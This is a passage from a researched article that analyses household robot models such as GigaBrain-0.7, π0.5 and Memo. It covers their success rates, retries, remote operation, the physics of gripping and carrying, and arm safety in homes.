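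GigaBrain-0.7's lead over π0.5 is more certain than any single success rate. GigaBrain-0.7 heated food successfully in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 of 20 for π0.5. If the two models were equally good at this task, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For the gap in washing up, where each model made ten attempts, the probability is about 1%. GigaBrain-0.7 also scored higher on six of the seven tasks and tied on the other. If the models were equally good, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six untied tasks.

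### An advantage on its own robot

Part of GigaBrain-0.7's lead probably comes from having roughly 9,000 hours of H01 data in its training set. π0.5 came out in April 2025, seven months before GigaAI unveiled the H01, so it had to learn to control the robot entirely from the demonstrations in post-training.

Ye and colleagues also ran five of the seven tasks on the AgileX PiPER, a low-cost pair of tabletop arms that many laboratories use. GigaBrain-0.7 had an average success rate of 84.9% there and π0.5 had 76.6%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. On the H01, the averages for the same five tasks were 66.8% and 45.2%, a gap of 21.6 points. π0.5 could clearly do the cube-sorting task, since it succeeded in 95% of attempts on the PiPER, but it succeeded in 8.3% on the H01.

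GigaAI's model controls GigaAI's robot better, which may be all an owner cares about, but the comparison is weaker evidence that the three-system design is better than Physical Intelligence's. It also leaves out the American company's newer model, π0.7, which Ye and colleagues cite but did not test. Physical Intelligence writes that robots usually get their best results on a skill after extra training for it, but reports that π0.7 matches the company's specially trained models in speed and robustness on several dexterous skills without that training.

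A comparison outside GigaAI's laboratory shows a smaller lead. On RoboChallenge, a public test for robot-control models, GigaBrain-0.1 ranked first in February 2026 with an average success rate of 51.67%, against 42.67% for π0.5, according to Wang and colleagues. In GigaAI's H01 tests, π0.5 did better, with 45.2% against 43.2% for GigaBrain-0.1. A lead of a few points can therefore disappear with a different robot and different tasks.

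A laboratory with PiPER arms could train the released model, GigaAI's *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base* (2026), on its own demonstrations and repeat several of the newer tests. The results for kitchen chores are harder to check because GigaAI published them only for the H01.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks without post-training

GigaAI also tested GigaBrain-0.7 straight after its general training, before it had practiced any particular chore. This test comes closer to measuring what a new owner would want, a robot that can do the housework on the day it arrives.

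The H01 had an average success rate of 58.3% on three complex tasks that resembled its training data: folding crumpled clothes, tidying a couch and disposing of rubbish. The individual rates were 80%, 55% and 40%. On three unfamiliar tasks, which were folding clothes, sorting items and heating food in a microwave, the average fell to 13.3%. The individual rates were 30%, 10% and 0%, so the robot failed at the microwave task at least 70% of the time.

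The PiPER arms also succeeded less often on unfamiliar complex tasks, averaging 26.7% compared with 63.3% on familiar ones, so the drop is not limited to the H01.

The gap between 85% for heating food after post-training and at most 30% without it has at least two causes. The robot had practised for the first test but not for the second, and the second involved new objects, layouts or instructions. The two tasks may also have had different steps. Without post-training, the robot averaged 58.3% on familiar tasks, well above the 13.3% on unfamiliar ones but below most of the post-trained scores. This suggests that both practice and familiarity matter.

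A stranger's kitchen would probably fall between the two conditions. Most microwaves have a door, a handle or button and a control panel, so little about them would be entirely new to a model with 37,000 hours of training. But the kitchen, the dishes and perhaps the order would be unfamiliar at once, which is the hardest case for the model.

Newer models from other companies have reduced this gap on some tasks. 杨 (2026), in *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7*, reported results for a model that the Chinese company Galaxea released in late November. In one task, its robot had to track an object under a cup while someone shuffled the cups. In the other, it watched a person sort objects into boxes and then had to follow the same rule. The robot succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at each task under familiar conditions, but in 80% of cup attempts and 66.7% of sorting attempts under unfamiliar ones. Additional training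 in learning from examples raised the averages to 96.7% and 93.3%.

Both are short tabletop tasks, and a gap of a few points on them does not show that the same robot could heat dinner in a new kitchen. Without any post-training, Galaxea's model succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts (48%) to pick something up and put it somewhere else. Heating food requires several such movements in a row.

### Picking the object the user named

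A robot can also fail by doing the wrong task, such as heating the bread instead of the wings. Ye and colleagues tested for this with six short tasks whose instructions specified a colour, an object or a direction, such as the fork to the left of the plate. Moving the wrong fork counted as a failure, even if the robot moved it neatly.

After post-training, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged an 84.2% success rate on the H01, compared with 75.2% for π0.5. It pressed the right button every time, but its success rate with spoons was 56.3%, compared with 34.4% for π0.5. π0.5 did slightly better when the H01 had to pick out a particular piece of tableware, succeeding 66.7% of the time compared with 61.1% for GigaBrain-0.7.

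The success rate was 100% for cleaning up the dishes but, surprisingly, only 61.1% for moving one piece of tableware. One explanation is that the robot does not need to choose between dirty dishes if they all have to go to the same place. The training also differed. GigaAI post-trained a separate model for each of the longer chores, whereas one model had to learn all six short tasks. The S1's owner would expect one robot to do every chore and follow every instruction, which is closer to training one model for all the tasks.

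The reporter's order in Wuhan was probably easier than the spoon test because bread and chicken wings look nothing alike. A choice between two similar packets of bread would have better tested whether the robot had understood the words.

### What the world model adds

Ye and colleagues compared four versions of GigaBrain-0.7 to measure the benefit of the world model's two aids. One version had neither aid, one had only the picture of the intended result, one had only the progress signal, and one had both.

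| Task and robot | Measure | Neither | Picture | Progress signal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes folding, PiPER | Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothes folding, PiPER | Average time | 107 s | 83 s | 79 s | 75 s |
| Gift wrapping, PiPER-X | Success rate | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Cube sorting, Maker H01 | Success rate | 40% | 50% | 45% | 55% |

The PiPER-X is a variant of the same tabletop arms. Folding took 30% less time with both aids. If each attempt was one garment, a basket of 20 would take 25 minutes instead of about 36. GigaAI calculated times only for versions that completed the task at least once, which excludes gift wrapping without the aids.

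Ye and colleagues also gave each attempt a task score, which measures progress as well as the final outcome. For folding, the score rose from 68.3% without the aids to 88.3% with both, even though every version had a 100% success rate. The paper does not explain why successful attempts lost points, but the reason could be untidy folds or fumbled grasps. An owner might therefore be less satisfied with the laundry than the success rate suggests.

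Gift wrapping provides the clearest evidence that the world model helps. With ten attempts each, a gap of zero successes to eight would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The H01 results are much weaker evidence. Assuming 20 attempts each, cube sorting improved from 8 successes to 11, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

The task scores for the cubes are better evidence that the H01 improved, with the average rising from 55% without the aids to 87.5% with both. Even if every successful attempt earned full marks, the failed ones must have averaged at least 72% with the aids, compared with a minimum of only 25% without them. The H01 may often have come close to finishing, with perhaps one cube out of place. Nearly finishing a chore is sometimes good enough, as when the robot leaves one toy on the carpet, but it is less useful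 when the robot does everything except start the microwave.

In the main comparison with π0.5, GigaBrain-0.7 sorted the cubes in 41.7% of attempts, which is closer to the 40% for the version without the aids than to the 55% for the full version. This could be chance, or GigaAI may have run the main comparison without the world model. If it did, the 85% success rate for heating food might improve with the world model on.

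### How errors add up over twelve steps

For the roughly twelve steps of heating the wings, with independent steps, no retries and the same chance p of success at each step, the chance of completing the chore is:

P = p¹²

At 95% per step, this gives 0.95¹², or 54%. To reach 85% overall, the robot needs 0.85^(1/12), or about 98.7% per step.

The difference between GigaBrain-0.7 and π0.5 at heating food is larger per step than their overall success rates of 85% and 50% suggest. If the H01's test also had twelve steps, π0.5's 50% corresponds to 94.4% per step. It would get one step in 18 wrong, while GigaBrain-0.7 would get one in 74 wrong. Because there were few attempts, GigaBrain-0.7's overall rate could be anywhere from 64% to 95%, or 96.3% to 99.6% per step.

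The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. Glare on the counter or a slippery dish can make every step harder. Suppose the robot succeeds at 99% of steps in half the attempts, when conditions are good, and 91% in the other half, when they are bad. The average per step is still 95%, but the robot completes the chore 60% of the time instead of 54%, because its failures are concentrated in the bad attempts. A user would see the robot usually work well but often fail in the late afternoon, when the sun is on the worktop.

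### What changes if the robot can retry

The main objection to this arithmetic is that a robot can retry a failed step. If the gripper slips off the microwave handle, for example, the robot loses only a few seconds. With one retry for each failed step, a robot that succeeds on 95% of tries would complete 99.75% of steps and 97% of twelve-step chores. To complete 85% of these chores, a robot would need to succeed on only about 88% of tries.

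A retry helps only if the robot notices the failure and can still put it right. If r is the share of failures for which both are true, the chance of completing a step becomes:

s = p + (1 − p) × r × p

The first term covers success at the first try. The second covers a failure that the robot can repair, followed by a successful second try. With p = 95% and twelve steps, the results are:

| Share of failed steps that the robot notices and can retry | Chance of completing the chore |
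|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 100% | 97% |

A robot that repairs four-fifths of its failures would thus achieve about the same result as the H01 in the heating test, even though its movements fail one time in 20. GigaAI's 85% could come from very precise movements, good recovery or both. The success rate alone does not show which, but the number of retries per attempt or a video of every run would.

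Noticing the failure can be the harder part. 智东西's *六项成绩超Astra！上海独角兽推出新模型，机器人这回真能读懂任务进度了* (2026) describes a robot that has to put blocks in a bowl, put the bowl in a microwave and close the door. If it opens the door but fails to pick up the bowl, it must not go on to the next step, because it would end up closing the microwave with nothing inside.

The Shanghai company Daxiao Robotics (大晓机器人) designed the model ACE-Brain-0.7 to track which steps of a task have succeeded or failed. It averaged 76.5 points on six public tests of reasoning about robot tasks. Two of the strongest general AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 73.5 and 72.7. All three scored well below full marks, so robots probably still miss some failures that a person would spot immediately.

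Other failures are obvious but can't be fixed. A robot that drops the wings on the floor can detect the mistake, but it can no longer serve them. Counting these failures understates how much they matter in a kitchen, because someone has to clean up afterwards.

### How far the results apply to the Wuhan flat

On 5 June, the S1 could not have been running the finished version of the model used in the H01 tests. GigaBrain-0.1, which dates from February or earlier, heated food successfully in 40% of attempts, and GigaBrain-0.7 did so in 85% by August. If the S1's software was between these two versions, its success rate with the same amount of practice may also have been between 40% and 85%. The reporter's single run does little to narrow that range.

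But the S1 may have had far more practice than the H01. Ye and colleagues do not say how many demonstrations the H01 received for each chore, whereas the team in Wuhan gave the S1 more than a thousand rounds per step in the same flat. GigaAI had already shown that concentrated practice could work very well. In February, Wang and colleagues reported almost complete success with GigaBrain-0.5M* at folding laundry, packing boxes and making espresso, sustained over repeated runs.

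In the August paper, robots post-trained on demonstrations completed four difficult tasks in an average of 30% of attempts. Learning from recordings of their own attempts raised the average to 57.5%, and further practice with human corrections raised it to 100%. One task, similar to heating food in length but not in setting, required the H01 to fetch a workpiece, carry it to an assembly station, fit a bearing and return the finished part. The success rate on this task rose from 20% to 60% and then to 100%. The scores for individual tasks are all multiples of 10%, so the perfect results may again come from ten attempts per task.

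A success rate above 85% is therefore plausible for the breakfast run in the practice flat. The rate could be much lower for the same order in a home the S1 had never entered, since the H01's success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 13.3%, although the S1 would at least map the home first.

The S1's success rate is also uncertain because its body may differ from the H01's. π0.5's results with the cubes show how far the success rate can fall when a model controls a robot it has had little training on. If the bodies do differ, the practice in Wuhan could have made up for some of the difference.

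The S1 also has to drive between the counter, the microwave and the table. A robot that stops its base ten centimetres too far from the microwave can fail the chore even if its arms work correctly. The H01 results do not show how much driving the kitchen chores involved. In EBench, a simulated test that includes tasks for mobile robots, long tasks and precise handling, GigaBrain-0.7 completed 33.3% of the tasks and π0.5 completed 28.1%. Not all of these tasks are household chores, so the figures are not estimates of the S1's success rate.

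GigaAI tested each chore separately, but a morning's housework combines several. The H01's success rates allow a rough estimate for fetching the bread, heating the food and cleaning up the dishes, using household item storage as a substitute for fetching the bread. If the chores are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.917 × 0.85 × 1.00, or 78%. A robot doing this routine once a day would fail about three times a fortnight.

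The real success rate could be lower, because each test presumably started with everything in its proper place. In a chain of chores, the robot starts each one with things wherever the previous one left them. If it heats breakfast and puts the plate too near the edge of the table, the heating still counts as a success, but the plate could fall when the robot clears up.

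## Speed and errors of household robots in other homes

Shen and Du's article on the Wuhan visit also describes slow and error-prone household robots, citing only "some media reports" about people who had tried robot housekeeping services. According to the article, a robot can take more than five minutes to tidy four books, often takes more than ten to fold one garment, and sometimes spills the water when reaching for a mug. The article does not name the robots, companies or cities involved. These figures do not describe the SeeLight S1, because GigaAI had not yet placed one with an ordinary family in early June.

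The complaints are probably about X Square Robot, a Chinese company that was sending robots to paying customers that spring. Its users described similar delays, but the link is circumstantial. It is unknown how many homes the figures come from or whether the times include driving to a shelf.

Robots have trouble picking up books that are lying flat, which may help explain why four books took five minutes, or 75 seconds each. Beijing Daily's *图书整理员的活儿，机器人全包了！* (2026) describes a contest in a school library in August, where robots had to clear five books from a desk. A two-legged robot with fingered hands could not grip the covers and dropped a book, even though a person was steering it by remote control. Another robot, with grippers like the S1's, pushed each book over the edge of the desk until part of it stuck out, then gripped it there. The easiest method was a suction cup. On a crowded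 coffee table, a robot with grippers might first have to clear a path to the edge.

### A visit from X Square's robot

X Square runs its cleaning service with 58.com, a Chinese platform for household help. 操 (2026) reported in *全球首个机器人保洁员“上岗”* that the service launched in Shenzhen in March. By June it also covered Beijing and about 200 households had booked, according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms*. A three-hour visit costs 149 yuan ($22). The price covers a complete clean by a person, as 梁 (2026) notes in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, so the customer's flat gets cleaned even if the robot does none of the work.

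A cleaner, an engineer and the robot arrive together. The cleaner talks to the customer and does the heavy work, while the robot tidies the living room and does some basic cleaning. If the customer objects to the robot, it stays switched off.

The robot in the Beijing flat that AFP visited was a Quanta X1 Pro, a wheeled machine with two claws. It used its cameras to look for things to tidy, picked up rubbish and folded clothes lying on a sofa. The engineer said that later versions would respond to spoken commands. The service therefore tests how well the robot handles objects in strangers' homes, but not whether it can turn a spoken request into a chore, as the S1 did in Wuhan.

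The robot took several minutes to fold one pair of trousers. It raised its upper body to pull the fabric taut, laid the trousers flat and folded them in half. The customer thought the result was quite good. This was faster than the ten minutes that Shen and Du mention, but one pair is too small a sample to contradict them.

The robot did worse for other users. 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026) reports that the robot often took several minutes to start a simple action while tidying a desk, and that it could not find the shoe cabinet when it was supposed to put shoes away. A job that took the cleaner one minute could take the robot half an hour. At that rate, the robot would do six minutes of a cleaner's work in a three-hour visit.

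A slow robot can still help if the cleaner is busy elsewhere. Lin Meiqiong, the cleaner in the Beijing flat, told AFP that the robot had reduced her workload "a bit". Mistakes are more of a problem, because someone has to find and correct them. 梁 says the robot may put slippers in the kitchen or stop halfway through wiping a table.

In April, X Square's chief executive, Wang Qian, said that the cleaner and the robot could now visit largely without staff on site. Wang, quoted in *对话自变量CEO王潜* (赵, 2026), said that when the robot detects that it cannot do something, it sends a signal and a remote employee takes over until the difficulty is past. In June, however, engineers were still accompanying the robots to provide support and keep people safe.

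Remote support may also explain some of the robot's long pauses. A vision-language-action model normally calculates its next movements in a fraction of a second, so several minutes of "thinking" suggest another cause. For example, the robot may be repeatedly failing to choose a step or waiting for a remote employee. X Square has not published how often its employees take over.

By August, customers had complained about noise as well as slowness. In an interview with 温 (2026) in *机器人进家庭*, Gan Ruyi, the X Square partner in charge of algorithms, accepted that the technology needed to improve and said that real users do not follow a script. Gan said the company wanted to find the robot's limits through paid work instead of waiting until the technology was perfect.

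### How much a remote operator does

Companies differ in how much housework their robots do without human control. Tau Robotics, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, offers a cleaning service in San Francisco. Its robots mop floors, pick up litter and wash their own hands, but a person controls them throughout, according to 量子位's *“天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026).

Tau shows its videos at normal speed, while most companies play their household demonstrations at least twice as fast, and some at four times the speed. Tau's robots can apparently work at a watchable pace when a person makes the decisions, which suggests that other robots are slow at least partly because of their software. The evidence is limited because Tau chose the clips and its robots have different bodies from the others.

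Weave Robotics, another American company, uses remote operators only when its robots get stuck. Its Isaac 0 folds clothes at a table, and the $7,999 Isaac 1 also moves around the home and picks up toys. If the model cannot handle an oddly shaped garment, a specialist makes a correction that may last five to ten seconds and then hands control back, according to 爱范儿's *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026). Short corrections could make remote help cheap. If each robot needed ten seconds of help every ten minutes, one person could help up to 60 robots, provided that no two got stuck at once.

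The strongest recent results from unfamiliar homes come from Sunday, an American company whose robot is called Memo. In the autumn of 2026, Memo folded laundry in 20 homes it had never been in. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo completed 121 folding sessions over several weeks and handled 1,860 garments, about 15 per session. Sunday did not train its model further for the new homes, and the robots had no hardware failures.

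Remote operators could take over from Memo too. It worked without them for 99.8% of its task time, and the average intervention lasted less than three minutes. How often someone had to help depends on how long the folding took and how short the interventions were. The table gives the frequency for three assumed folding times.

| Assumed time per garment | Total folding time | Time with an operator (0.2%) | Fewest possible interventions | Interventions if each lasted ten seconds |
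|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 31 hours | 3.7 minutes | 2 | 22 |
| 3 minutes | 93 hours | 11.2 minutes | 4 | 67 |
| 10 minutes | 310 hours | 37.2 minutes | 13 | 223 |

The same 99.8% could therefore mean either that an operator helped in two of the 121 sessions or that one helped almost twice per session. A slower robot also gets a higher percentage for the same amount of help. If a robot needs 30 seconds of help with a basket of laundry, it works alone for 98.3% of the session when the basket takes half an hour, and for 99.7% when it takes two and a half hours.

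Memo's 99.8% reflects how rarely operators stepped in, not how often it succeeded, since a robot can fold a shirt badly without any help. Figure's robots completed about 56% of the chores they attempted in 30 unfamiliar homes. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Memo is nearly twice as reliable. Memo's result is still impressive because the 20 homes had different tables, lighting and clothes, and operators would have had to step in far more often if the model had worked only in familiar rooms.

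These results don't allow a fair comparison of speed with the Wuhan run, because the S1's only published time is for fetching bread and heating chicken wings, while the other robots' published results are for tidying and laundry. Folding is the only chore they share, and no folding time has been published for the S1. GigaAI's tabletop arms folded clothes in 75 seconds on average, after training for that task in a laboratory. The S1 had also practised in the Wuhan flat, whereas Memo was new to its 20 homes. Memo's results are therefore better evidence that a robot can work in an unfamiliar home, though its chore involved no appliances or hot food.

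### Holson's challenges

Robots are learning new household skills faster than some specialists expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 challenges for robots. The easier ones included opening a door with a round knob. Gold-medal challenges included unlocking a door with a key, and buttoning a man's shirt and hanging it up.

Holson expected the hardest challenges to take a year or 18 months. Physical Intelligence, whose π0.5 model GigaAI used for comparison, completed 11 of the 15 challenges in about three months. Its robot washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-waste bag. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He has since published a harder set of challenges.

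The method resembles GigaAI's post-training in using hundreds of remote-controlled demonstrations of each task. Holson warned that the result might not work with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step towards working in more varied conditions seemed to take about ten times as much data, so recording would take weeks or months instead of days.

A video of a robot completing a task is significant if experts had thought the task impossible, but such videos, including GigaAI's promotional one, are little evidence of daily reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers would need about 300 successes in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate that did five chores a day would still fail about once every 20 days.

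Holson gave the example of Waymo, whose cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but which did not sell him a ride until 2024. He had once thought home robots were at least 15 years away, but by the time of the interview he had lowered that to at least six. Memo's autumn test took place after the interview and suggests that, at least for folding, changes of table and lighting are already less of an obstacle than he feared. It does not show whether the same robot could learn to cook as quickly.

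### Force, water and cloth

Many of the mistakes come from judging force. Suppose a gripper lifts a mug by pressing on it from both sides. Friction has to support the weight, so each side must press with a force N of at least:

N = mg / 2μ

Here, m is the mass of the mug and its contents, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the gripper's surface holds on. For a 400-gram mug and a coefficient of 0.5, each side of the gripper must press with about 4 newtons. If the mug is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, each side must press with about 8 newtons, although the mug looks almost the same. Always gripping hard would hold a wet ceramic mug but crush a paper cup.

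People tighten their grip when they feel an object begin to slip. Touch sensors for robots are expensive and delicate compared with cameras, so Physical Intelligence and Sunday put a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers. The model can estimate force from how far the rubber fingertips bend or how much a slice of bread gives way under a knife. Holson was surprised at how well this works. It probably works less well for a hard, slippery mug, which hardly changes shape before it slides. 房 and colleagues report that Chen Yihao's centre in Zhejiang is developing grippers that sense temperature and texture to help a robot choose its grip.

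Water adds a reason to move slowly. When a mug speeds up sideways, the surface of the water tilts, and the water climbs the trailing side by roughly:

h = (d / 2) × (a / g)

where d is the width of the mug and a is its acceleration. In a mug 8 centimetres wide that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the water rises about 0.8 centimetres. Halving the acceleration halves the rise. A jerky start makes the water slosh higher still, so a robot that carries a full mug gently has to be slow unless it can tilt the mug to compensate, as a waiter does with a tray.

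Cloth is difficult to fold because its shape changes with every touch. X Square's robot stretched the trousers before folding them, so that gravity and tension removed most of the creases. This takes extra time, but a robot that folded a crumpled garment without stretching it would probably have to start again.

### Centimetre errors and people nearby

The position a robot calculates from its cameras can be off by a centimetre in the mixed light of a home. That may be enough for one finger of the gripper to touch a mug before the other and tip it over, which would explain the spilled water in Shen and Du's article.

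The error can also be dangerous. Sun Tao of Tianjin University told 房 and colleagues that most humanoids have stiff arms, whose motors push the hand towards a set position even if something is in the way. A small error in vision can then drive the arm into an object with the force of tens of kilograms. Such an arm behaves roughly like a spring, with a force equal to its stiffness times the error. If the stiffness is 30 newtons per millimetre, a one-centimetre error produces 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30-kilogram child.

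With a stiffness of one newton per millimetre, the same error would produce only 10 newtons, a gentle push. But a one-kilogram dish would make the arm sag by about a centimetre unless the software compensated for the weight. A robot therefore has to trade safety against precision. Sun's team is trying to reduce this trade-off with lighter arms modelled on muscles and tendons.

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, alleged in a lawsuit against the company that a Figure 02 robot had malfunctioned in an internal test and cut a quarter-inch-deep groove in a stainless-steel refrigerator door. 房 and colleagues do not attribute the malfunction to a vision error, so the alleged incident illustrates the strength of the arm more than the cause Sun described.

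The simplest precaution is to slow the robot down. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm with an effective mass of five kilograms carries 2.5 joules at one metre per second but about 0.6 at half that speed. However, each movement then takes twice as long. Chen's centre is working on ultrasonic sensors that would slow a robot only when a person or object comes near, like parking sensors on a car, and a pressure-sensitive skin that stops it on contact.

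For now, robots also need a person who can press an emergency stop, Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University told AFP, and the industry has no generally recognised safety standards. Gu Jie, the chief executive of Fourier, thinks older people need a robot that can hand over a glass of water predictably and safely, not one that does somersaults. He also calls the models' weakness in unfamiliar surroundings a major obstacle, according to Zhou and Guo's *Humanoid Robots Swap Dance Moves for Household Chores*.

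Slowing down for people would also affect the S1. In a family kitchen at breakfast, someone would walk past it every minute or so, and a child might stop to watch. If the robot slowed or paused each time, the bread and chicken wings could take well over eight minutes, even without mistakes.
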